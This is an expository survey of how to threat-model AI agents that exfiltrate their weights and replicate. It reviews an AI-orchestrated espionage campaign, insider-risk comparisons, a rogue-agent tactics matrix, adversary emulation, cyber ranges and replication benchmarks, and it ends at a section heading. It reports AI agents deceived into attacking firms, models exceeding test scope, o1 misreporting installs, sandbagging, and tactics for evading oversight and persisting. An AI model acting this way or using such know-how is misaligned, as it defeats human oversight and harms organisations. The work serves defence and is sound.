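The account holder with the highest score was GTG-1002, a group that MITRE describes as probably linked to China. In September 2025 it used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security-testing tools so that it could run them itself as well as give advice. They also persuaded it that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

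Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100, although they counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is comparable to dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk. Several low-risk accounts had more than 30 techniques. Counts also vary by source. MITRE's own list for the campaign has 26 entries and omits two techniques for getting into other machines that Guru and colleagues include, even though MITRE's description of the campaign mentions lateral movement.

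GTG-1002 stood out because Claude linked the steps together and decided much of what to do next. A list of techniques does not show this. The list would have been identical if a team of people had used the same 30 techniques over several months and chosen every step themselves. Guru and colleagues therefore argue that ATT&CK lacks entries for the behaviour that matters most: an AI system directing a whole attack, deciding in real time where to go next, and acting without human intervention. They propose new categories that cut across the existing tactics, and in June 2026 they reported that Anthropic was discussing the matter with MITRE.

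MITRE could reasonably leave the catalogue as it is. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that MITRE catalogues behaviour, not particular tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. The Anthropic study partly supports this, since all 13,873 observations fitted existing categories. The existing labels are probably enough for a defender who wants to detect individual steps. They are less useful for judging how far an agent could get with nobody directing it, which is the main concern about replication. An attack graph would show how the steps connect but, like the labels, would not record whether a person or a model chose them.

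MITRE's summary of the October 2026 release mentions new AI-related techniques but no category for autonomous orchestration. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* was already in version 19 and treats the human operators as the adversary throughout. In most of its lines, "the adversary" uses Claude Code for tasks such as mapping a network or testing stolen passwords. The entry lists Claude Code under Obtain Capabilities, the same technique that covers the network scanners and password crackers the operators acquired.

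This is a fair description of GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the operations as autonomous but under human supervision. According to MITRE, the operators divided the attacks into tasks and reviewed what Claude had collected before any data left the victim's network. A rogue agent would have no such operators, so MITRE would have to make the AI system the adversary to describe its actions in this way.

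## What changes when the attacker is the AI system itself?

An AI agent that misuses the account its company gave it resembles a dishonest employee more than an intruder, and since 2025 several writers have described such agents as insiders. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who has access to things an organisation values and exploits that access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. Martin and Mercer find that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

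If they are right, a threat model for self-exfiltration should start with an attacker who is already inside the network, whereas the MITRE catalogues start with one who has to get in.

### Starting inside

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum for the US government, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) develop this comparison. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reduce the official definitions of insider risk to two conditions. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other assets, and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. AI models now meet the first condition in some very sensitive places, including classified US military networks. For the second, they list behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments, such as sabotage, blackmail and self-exfiltration. They list covert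 privilege escalation separately because it mainly widens the access with which a model could do damage. They conclude that the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff.

The evidence does not support a conclusion quite that strong. Pistillo and colleagues cite several experiments on self-exfiltration and replication, but in one of them, by Air and colleagues, the agents were instructed to copy a model, so they did not betray anyone's trust. Pistillo and colleagues themselves caution that behaviour in adversarial experiments may not carry over to deployment.

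The comparison holds even if the model is not scheming, because the definition includes unintentional harm. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* reports that Google DeepMind has analysed a million of agents' coding tasks. Most of the incidents it flagged came from agents misunderstanding their instructions or pursuing a goal too aggressively.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to detect a loss of control over AI from publicly available information, distinguishes two cases. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers its own money and computing power. In the other, an agent stays in the institution that deployed it and misuses the access it has there. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the second agent skips three of ATT&CK's tactics: Reconnaissance (gathering information about a target), Resource Development (preparing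 accounts, tools and servers for an attack) and Initial Access. It doesn't need to break in, so there is no malicious code for security software to flag and no breach to set off an alarm.

Suppose the accounting firm gives its payroll manager's job to an AI agent. The attack-graph tool that Ou and colleagues built would find no violation in the agent's access to the payroll records, because the policy permits it. The tool does not model what the agent then uses the records for.

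The claim about skipped tactics is weaker for self-exfiltration. An agent that copies its weights needs somewhere outside to put them, and arranging that is a form of Resource Development, even though it happens late and from the inside. Bollinger and colleagues use that tactic elsewhere in their paper to classify an agent's unusual requests to cloud providers.

Human insiders do not always skip the early tactics either. MITRE's catalogue of techniques that insiders use against computer systems contained 47 techniques by March 2024, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *more threat informed in more ways with more defenders* (2024). That is about a fifth as many as ATT&CK lists today. The Center's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats* notes that all of them are also in ATT&CK. They include scanning a network and setting up accounts for later use, which ATT&CK places under Reconnaissance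 and Resource Development. The Center also notes that MITRE had validated ATT&CK's sources of evidence and countermeasures against external attackers. It expects many or most of them to work for insiders too, with some differences. An analyst modelling an AI insider would have to extend them again, from human insiders to AI systems.

An agent's actions also stop looking authorised once it leaves its own organisation. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents were insiders at OpenAI but ordinary intruders at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system drove the intrusion "end to end" and that the company detected it largely with its own AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, doubts that every victim would have done as well. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) also covers three incidents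 in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

### How good is the comparison?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the analogy with human insiders "precise". In Chu's view, the most dangerous human insiders are people who have absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals without anyone coercing them. They pass audits and do valuable work until they meet a situation the audits did not cover. Training could produce the same flaw in an AI agent without any outside attacker.

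Chu adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This follows from Chu's definition, which includes only agents that behave correctly during evaluation. Testing is still useful against misaligned agents that misbehave during evaluation, which are insider threats in the ordinary sense.

An investigator whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed was much more sceptical and called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts who discover a new hacking group can infer a lot from its finances, its legal exposure and the politics of the state behind it. A rogue AI agent has no such background, and the investigator compared it to an alien invasion. Bollinger and colleagues find this argument persuasive for an agent that has escaped, but not for one still working in an institution, because investigators there know its assigned objectives, its access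 and the people it is meant to serve.

Chu and the investigator may both be right, since Chu is writing about insiders and the investigator was talking about human attackers in general. The insider comparison would then be most useful for the part of an attack path before the agent copies itself out, and less useful for the part after.

### Copies, speed, bodies and hardware

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. His team borrows heavily from the security practices that companies use against malicious employees, but he warned that "AI is systematically different from humans" (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*).

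For replication, the most important difference is probably that an AI system can exist in many copies. A company can remove most of the threat from a dishonest employee by dismissing them and closing their account. Closing one agent's account doesn't stop other agents that run on the same weights and may be inclined to do the same thing. One of the experts in Bollinger and colleagues' study suggested that copies of one model inside and outside an organisation could work together. Copies also help the defender in one respect, because what a tester learns about one is evidence about all the others, while vetting one employee reveals nothing about the next. This evidence is imperfect, because copies with different instructions and tools may behave differently.

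AI agents can also work much faster than people, and without breaks. IST reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July intrusion contains roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Bollinger and colleagues think an agent could gather resources in hours rather than the weeks or months a human campaign takes. Working faster helps less with moving the weights, because the network connection limits the transfer speed.

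An agent that works without tiring may also be easier to notice. Three experts told Bollinger and colleagues that human attackers do as little as they need to, whereas an autonomous AI system would tend to do far more than its goal requires. The experts were making informed guesses, as none of them knew of a confirmed attack by a rogue AI system when interviewed.

Most AI systems have no body, which RUSI's commentators consider a significant difference "at least for now". Some human insiders whom Pistillo and colleagues describe took documents and storage devices home. An AI system cannot carry its weights out of the building, so it would have to send them over a network or rely on a person. Stopping self-exfiltration therefore means guarding fewer routes than stopping a human thief.

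Unlike an employee who leaves with a secret, an AI system that exfiltrates itself needs computing power to function. Bollinger and colleagues see this dependence as a promising basis for detection, but their interviewees thought detection would be difficult in practice because a rogue agent's use of cloud computers looks much like other automated traffic.

The paper also discusses an escape that does not involve the weights. An agent could run only its harness elsewhere and pay for access to a commercial model, which Bollinger and colleagues estimate would cost around $75 a day for a very active agent. This would be much easier than moving and running a large model. But the model's provider could still cut the agent off, so the developer would not have lost control in the way that makes self-exfiltration so serious.

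The existing methods are closely tied to people. In 2024, for example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense added "Observable Human Indicators" to its insider catalogue, and it is unclear what would replace them for an AI agent. RUSI's commentators say that specialists already struggle to find valid warning signs in human staff, and that knowing what to look for in an AI system is harder still.

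### The Loss of Control Threat Matrix

At least two catalogues in which the AI system is the attacker appeared in 2026. Google DeepMind published TRAIT&R, a taxonomy of rogue-AI tactics, in June, and Kahn reports that it is closely modelled on ATT&CK. A security practitioner wrote the other, *A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, and posted it online for others to correct and extend.

The practitioner treats a rogue agent as an intelligent insider and traces its actions from initial reconnaissance to attempts to survive a shutdown. The matrix has six tactics and 25 techniques, and each technique has one of four evidence labels. "Full" means agents have completed the technique end to end, "Partial" means they have completed part of it, "Theoretical" means the idea comes from existing literature, and "Proposed" means it comes from the practitioner.

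| Tactic | The agent's purpose | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its oversight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence Evasion | Get past monitoring and human oversight | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource Acquisition | Obtain money, computing power or human help | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | Copy its weights or valuable data outside | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
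| Replication | Run copies of itself on new machines | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | Keep operating despite attempts to stop it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| All tactics | | 4 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

The later steps have much less evidence behind them. All 14 techniques in the first four tactics are Full or Partial, but six of the 11 in the last two have not been demonstrated. Model Weight Exfiltration is Partial, as is Replication onto Compute, which means getting a copy to run on unmonitored hardware. Recursive Replication, in which a copy makes further copies without outside help, is Theoretical. All four Proposed techniques belong to Persistence, including Dormant Failover Replicas, which are backup copies that start only when the main ones go down.

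The Partial label covers too wide a range to be very informative. Command and Control (here, directing a network of compromised machines) is rated Partial although agents had almost no success at it. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is rated Partial because models have done it when researchers prompted or trained them to.

Some of the Full labels are also debatable. Organisational Data Exfiltration is labelled Full on the grounds that agents have done it in real environments without human oversight. The practitioner cites Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 campaign as a real-world example, but according to MITRE, humans oversaw this step of the campaign.

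The practitioner assumes that the agent actively pursues goals that conflict with its developer's, without addressing how it came to have them. The practitioner also assumes that the agent can carry out the techniques, which means it is at least as capable as the best current models. The matrix is meant to apply whatever permissions the agent starts with and however good the developer's security is. An analyst can therefore use it to list what a rogue agent might try, but not to estimate how likely such an agent is or whether it would succeed against a particular company.

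The matrix has no tactic for getting in, as the insider comparison would suggest. Resource Acquisition comes third, when the agent is already inside, whereas ATT&CK puts this kind of preparation before entry. More surprisingly, the matrix also has no tactic for privilege escalation or lateral movement. Control and Containment Evasion covers breaking out of the agent's own environment, and Host Propagation covers spreading to more machines, but Host Propagation belongs to Replication. The matrix therefore gives little detail on how an agent that starts without access to its own weights would get from its account to the server that holds them. The practitioner treats each technique as conditional on the access it requires, which leaves open how the agent would get that access.

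Like ATT&CK, the matrix is not an attack graph. Its tactics are loosely ordered and can overlap. The practitioner states one firm dependency, that a closed-weight model has to exfiltrate its weights before it can replicate.

The practitioner has no formal training in AI safety and expects specialists to find gaps and mistakes in the list. The labels come from published evaluations, many at least a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do. Newer results have already made some labels out of date, and the practitioner recommends repeating the evaluations with every major model release. Most of the evaluations took place in controlled settings, often with explicit instructions to the agent, so the practitioner asks readers not to treat even a Full label as a claim about what agents can do in real deployments.

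## How does adversary emulation work, and how has it been used to test AI systems?

In adversary emulation, testers choose a known attacker, carry out the techniques it has used before, and record which ones the defences prevented or detected. A company cannot learn this from a catalogue of techniques, because the result depends on details of its own defences, such as the firewall settings and who reads the alerts. The method works best for human groups with a long record of attacks, and an AI system that copies itself has no such record.

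### Rehearsing a known attacker

*Automatic Mapping of Unstructured Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) divides adversary emulation into two phases. In attack modelling, analysts read reports of a group's past intrusions, match the group's actions to ATT&CK techniques and arrange them into a plan. For the criminal group FIN6, they separated the steps that prepare an attack from those that achieve its final objective. In attack emulation, testers carry out the plan on a live network, usually a replica of the real one.

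Suppose the accounting firm is worried about a group that sends a malicious invoice, looks for saved passwords on the first machine it reaches and copies files out at night. The testers send the bookkeeper a harmless imitation of the invoice and then follow the group's other steps. For each step, they note whether the firm's security software blocked it, raised an alert or did neither. If the software blocks the invoice, they normally carry on as though the invoice had got through, because the firm also needs to know how its software handles the later steps.

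The testers also need a log of their own actions. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (Damodaran and Rowe, 2025) calls this log a proof of attack. It lists each step in order, with the time, the machine and whether the step succeeded. Without it, testers who see no alert can't tell whether the software missed the step or the step never ran.

Damodaran and Rowe of MITRE distinguish adversary emulation from penetration testing, where testers represent an unknown attacker and may use any technique that works. Open-ended red teaming allows the same freedom and is better for finding a way in that nobody has thought of. A fixed plan is better for comparing two security products because both face the same attack.

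A tester can also check one technique at a time, for example with Atomic Red Team, a library of small tests from the security company Red Canary. These tests are quick, but they do not show whether an attacker could link the steps. The firm might detect password searches in a test and still lose its payroll data because the intruder reaches the server before anyone reads the alert.

### How Caldera chooses a step

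Emulation by hand takes a lot of skilled work, so MITRE built Caldera, an open-source tool that automates much of it. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) describes its main parts. An "ability" carries out one ATT&CK technique on a particular operating system, and an "adversary" is a profile that puts several abilities in order. An "agent" (a small program on the target machine, not an AI agent) runs the abilities and returns the results to a server.

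Caldera can also choose the order of actions automatically. According to *Bounty Hunter* (2025), Caldera has more than 1,700 actions, and its most advanced decision method is the Look Ahead Planner. Before the test, the user gives a reward value to the actions that matter most, such as copying out sensitive files. The planner then checks which actions are possible now and which others each could make possible.

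In a simplified example, copying the payroll records is worth 100 and every other action is worth 1, and a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step the planner has to wait for it. Caldera controls the bookkeeper's laptop and has two actions available. Listing the printers leads nowhere, so its score is 1. Searching for saved passwords might produce one for the payroll server, which would allow a login, which would allow the copying. Its score is

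1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 100 = 82.9,

so Caldera searches for passwords. If it finds none, the precondition for logging in remains unmet and the planner has to choose among the remaining actions.

In an attack graph, a step's effects follow automatically, but in an emulation they are only predictions until the step has run. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* points out that the same command can succeed on one machine and fail on another because of a small difference in software version or security policy. One early failure can invalidate every later step. The paper's system sorts failures into types and tries a different remedy for each.

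*Bounty Hunter* also criticises Caldera and similar tools because many of them begin after the attacker has broken in, and because repeated runs usually produce identical sequences. The first limitation matters less for emulating an AI insider. The second is a problem for training, since defenders who have seen the sequence once know what comes next.

### Effects Language and repeatability

MITRE also runs emulations to evaluate security companies' products, where repetition is an advantage. Damodaran and Rowe designed Effects Language (EL) so that an analyst can draw an attack plan as a graph and a computer can run the graph directly.

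Each step in the graph stays inactive until the step before it finishes. It then waits for a specified condition, such as evidence in the system's logs that an earlier login worked, and carries out its action when the condition holds. Where branches meet, AND and OR nodes work as they do in an attack tree. The analyst can add delays, so that the emulation lasts for weeks as a real intrusion might, and time limits, so that one stalled step does not block the alternatives.

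Damodaran and Rowe recommend checking each condition as late as possible, because a defender may have undone an earlier step. EL does not need the usual assumption that attacks are monotonic, because it follows one written plan on a live network instead of searching for every possible path.

Two runs of the same EL graph may still differ. If a password search works in the first run but fails in the second, the second run may take another branch. The plan and the conditions for each step stay the same, and the log records which branch each run took.

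Damodaran and Rowe also prove that a run will reach its goal in a finite time if the graph has a path to the goal and no infinite loops or time limits, and if every condition that a step waits for eventually holds. The last requirement is strong because a good defence would prevent some of those conditions from ever holding. The theorem therefore rules out a fault in the way EL executes plans, but it does not show that an attack will succeed.

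EL's developers tested the language on MITRE's published plan for emulating Wizard Spider, a Russia-based crime group. The first emulation took 15.75 months with EL and 17 without. The saving was small because the team spent longer automating the scenario (seven months instead of five). Repeating the emulation took 2.95 months instead of seven. Running the attack took one person about a week, where it had previously taken ten people two months. These figures come from a single scenario and were reported by the developers themselves, but they suggest that most of the effort in an emulation goes into writing the first plan.

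### Testing the attacker instead

An emulation tests a defence against a fixed attacker. Evaluations of AI systems usually do the reverse, testing how far the AI system gets in a fixed network. Several groups nevertheless borrowed the structure of emulation in 2025, including its ordered steps and its reliance on records of real attacks. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs are still useful.

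MITRE designed its own framework, OCCULT (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025), to replace all-or-nothing tests with ones that relate an AI system's abilities to the tactics of real attackers. The usual test at the time was the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. *OCCULT* presents three trial benchmarks. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge about attacks, DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. Other tests had models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a network, where newer Llama and Mixtral models did markedly better than older ones. The simulation is more relevant to replication than the multiple-choice test, because a model can know what lateral movement is and still be unable to do it.

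In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with records of other attacks. From these they chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They divided each into the seven stages of a standard model of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions.

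Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take human attackers the most time, effort or expertise. If AI removes a bottleneck, attacks that only well-funded groups could afford may become common, whereas speeding up an already easy stage changes little. They identified the bottlenecks from past breaches and from experts' estimates of the relative resources each stage requires, and selected 50 unpublished CTF challenges that tested the skills involved.

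An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash was allowed 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy, four of the 28 medium and one of the 12 hard. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection but only 6.25% on exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had failed.

The idea of bottlenecks is useful for modelling replication, but the list of bottlenecks would need revision because the framework's costs are those of human attackers. An AI insider may need no effort to gain initial access, while finding somewhere to run a very large model could be the hardest step. None of the framework's seven kinds of attack aims to produce a running copy of the attacker.

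### Attacks across several machines

Many CTF challenges involve a single machine, so they reveal little about lateral movement. For *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines each. In 10 of them the attacker had to copy out important files, and in the other 30 it had to gain full control of certain machines.

When a model had to write its own commands, the best system the researchers tried, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4, succeeded in only three of the 40 networks. They compared its logs with attack graphs of several networks and found that 47 to 90% of what the system did, depending on the model and the network, was irrelevant to the goal. Even when it chose a relevant task, it often got the commands wrong, and failing to break into one machine could keep it from finding anything behind that machine. Caldera also did badly, and frequently attacked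 the machine it was meant to attack from.

Singer and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4 a different harness, Incalmo. The model chose among general tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and conventional programs carried them out. Other programs tracked what the attacker had discovered and used an attack graph to suggest routes. With Incalmo, the model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model usage.

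One of the networks was based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Nobody gave the model the intruders' plan, but it followed much the same route, from a public web server through saved passwords to 48 databases. The tester copied the victim's network and left the model to find these steps, whereas an emulation would have prescribed them.

A model's score with one harness can understate what it can do. A developer who had tested Sonnet 4 only with the first system might have concluded that it could not carry out such attacks, though it could with a better harness. But the networks contained only publicly known flaws and no defenders, so a score of 37 out of 40 does not mean that Incalmo would have succeeded against a company that was watching for it. The test also counted a network as a success if the attacker obtained any one of its critical files or machines.

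### The cyber ranges of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI did so because CTF challenges were too simple and rarely included the monitoring an attacker would meet in practice.

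One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power a model could use during an attempt improved performance by a roughly equal amount, with no sign of a plateau, so a model that stops halfway may have lacked computing power rather than ability.

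Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview later completed the industrial range too. It describes the ranges as tests of what a model can do after gaining initial access. An AI insider would start from a similar position.

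AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had a deliberate weak route for the models to find. Zero Energy has none, and its security controls are stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

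| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

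For a threat model of self-exfiltration, these results largely remove the doubt, reasonable in early 2025, about whether an AI agent can link many steps of an intrusion without human help. It is still uncertain how the same models would fare in a particular AI company's network, where the defenders may be better prepared and the target is a very large set of files.

Zero Energy is also further from emulation than The Last Ones because it has no planned route, so the testers cannot simply count how many expected steps a model completed. They repeat the starting conditions and let the attack vary, whereas EL repeats the plan. AISI's approach is better for discovering what a new model can do, but a company comparing two defences would need many runs to separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the model's choices.

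### An attacker nobody has observed

Emulation depends on a record of what the attacker did. Investigators have written many reports on groups such as Wizard Spider, but no rogue agent is known to have exfiltrated its own weights and set up a copy elsewhere. Testers therefore have no complete case to work from, and any plan will partly reflect their own ideas about how an AI system would behave.

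One reply is that testers can assemble a plan from steps that have been seen separately. Past intrusions by humans provide ample evidence of how attackers steal passwords, move through a network and send out large amounts of data. AI agents have also completed some of the steps. They escalated privileges and moved laterally in the July 2026 incident, and they installed working copies in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

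AISI's *Incident Report* also describes agents that exceeded their instructions during a routine test and took sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network but had access to the internet. It went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The model did not exfiltrate itself, but a tester could use the records to decide how an emulated agent should behave when its assigned route is blocked.

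Rodriguez and colleagues propose a similar combination for human attackers who use AI. They take the known techniques of a group such as APT42, an Iranian espionage group, and add evidence about which stages AI makes easier. There is no equivalent of APT42 for rogue agents, however, so each part of the plan may be realistic while the order, the timing and the reasons for moving between parts are guesses. An agent that had reached its weights might send them out at once or first spend days looking for a machine to run them on, and a defence could easily catch one approach and miss the other.

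If the testers get the weights out without setting off an alarm, the company has found a real weakness, whether or not a rogue agent would have taken the same route. If the defence stops them, the company has learned less, because a real agent might have tried something else. The same is true when testers emulate a human group, but such groups tend to keep some of their habits from one intrusion to the next, while AI models may change faster. For example, a plan based on the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, would have omitted whatever allowed GPT-6 Astra to solve it every time.

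## What do replication evaluations measure?

A cyber range measures how far an AI agent can get through a network, but the agent's goal is usually to obtain data or control of machines, not to leave a copy of itself running. Researchers have built separate tests for replication. Component suites test the necessary skills one at a time, such as renting a server or installing a model. In copying tests, an agent must produce a working copy of itself on a machine it is already allowed to use, although in a few recent ones it must also break in first. Propensity tests give the agent a task that doesn't call for copying itself and record whether it does so anyway. A high score on one type of test is only weak evidence of how the agent would score on the others.

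### Separate skills

The 12 tasks that Kinniment and colleagues published in 2023 ranged from finding a password in a file system to extending the amount of text a small language model could handle. Three were directly relevant to replication: installing an open model, GPT-J, on a rented Amazon server, writing a simple language-model agent, and making sure that an agent restarted whenever its machine did. The testers supplied accounts for most tasks because agents of the time often failed to sign up for web services, which would have hidden what else they could do.

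Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks that they thought were easier than real replication. An agent that could replicate in the wild should manage most or all of them, so an agent that fails them probably can't replicate. But an agent could pass all 12 and still be unable to replicate. The suite was therefore designed to give reassurance, which it could do only while models kept failing.

In 2023 the agents failed. On the restart task, an agent built on Claude guessed where its harness was instead of looking for it, and while testing its restart script it issued a command that would have shut the harness down. The command did no harm because the harness on the test machine was a stand-in and the real one ran elsewhere. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from able to replicate, but they would not say the same of the next generation. The released version of GPT-4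 had already completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful and harmless, not for anything like replication.

AI companies ran similar suites in 2024. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind called the ability "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the DeepMind tasks. One was to install Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Google's cloud and use it to answer a question. Another was to adapt a web-browsing agent to run on a locally installed model. The third was to write a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and have it spread to undefended machines on the same network. The agents, which used Gemini 1.0 models, completed few of the key tasks. Their worms relied on guesses about the targets'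 weaknesses instead of examining the targets.

OpenAI reported its results for o1 in a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. According to Pan and colleagues, o1 did well on subtasks related to replication and failed the main tasks. Some attempts looked like passes until OpenAI's staff read them. In several, the model had quietly installed an easier model than the task specified. An automatic check that tests only whether some model responds would have missed this.

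Later safety reports do not always treat replication as a separate category. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists the four areas its safety framework covered: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment. A model's ability to replicate would show up there only indirectly, for example through its hacking scores. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given replication a smaller role in their safety rules.

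### RepliBench and the trend since 2023

Black and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench in 2025. It has 20 task families in four domains: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

The measure behind that result, pass@10, counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

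pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which reaches 50% when p is only about 6.7%. This is a sensible measure for steps that an agent can fail quietly and try again, such as installing software on its own server. It is too generous for steps where the first failure alerts a defender or gets an account closed.

The UK AI Security Institute has since used part of RepliBench to track progress over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The suite includes passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new hardware and keeping their access to it.

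This rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the tasks are simplified. AISI warns that a model that passes them may be unable to do the same in a real setting, and it judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world. Agents have since completed much harder intrusions, including AISI's own Zero Energy range, so that judgement is weak evidence about current models.

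### Why component scores do not add up

In an attack graph, the effects of one step supply the preconditions of the next, whereas in a component suite the tester supplies them. Each task starts with a working account, an empty server or a set of files in a known place, regardless of what the agent did in the previous task. An agent may therefore pass the server-renting task with a server that has too little memory to run its model. Such a suite tests the steps of a path but not whether the result of each step is enough for the next, and Air and colleagues point out that nobody had run RepliBench's tasks as a single sequence.

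An agent's chance of completing a whole replication attempt depends on whether it can recover from failures, as well as on its success rate at each stage. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages, and all attempts are independent. With one try at each stage, it completes all four with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. With three tries at each stage, its chance of passing a stage rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and its chance of completing all four rises to about 0.77. A test of single steps would give the agent the same scores in both cases, because it does not measure whether the agent can recover from a failure.

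Experiments have found that models have trouble connecting the steps of replication. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as off-brand television boxes. In one test, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the individual steps, but made mistakes when combining them. When Air and colleagues split the work between an agent that broke in and a second agent that copied the files, the largest drop in success came at the handoff.

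Zhou and Freeman also report that the stronger GLM-5.2 and models above it did complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), the researchers had removed some of the security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records a more basic objection, that the model controlling the experiments ran elsewhere and so did not replicate itself. If the critics are right, the tests are evidence that a model can manage the process, but the controlling model would still depend on hardware that its operator could switch off.

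Component scores can also understate the danger, because there is more than one way to replicate. An agent that cannot pass an identity check might use a machine its operator has already paid for, and an agent that runs on an open-weight model does not have to exfiltrate its weights. Not every agent needs to succeed in all four of RepliBench's domains, so a low score in one domain rules out only the paths that depend on it.

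### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

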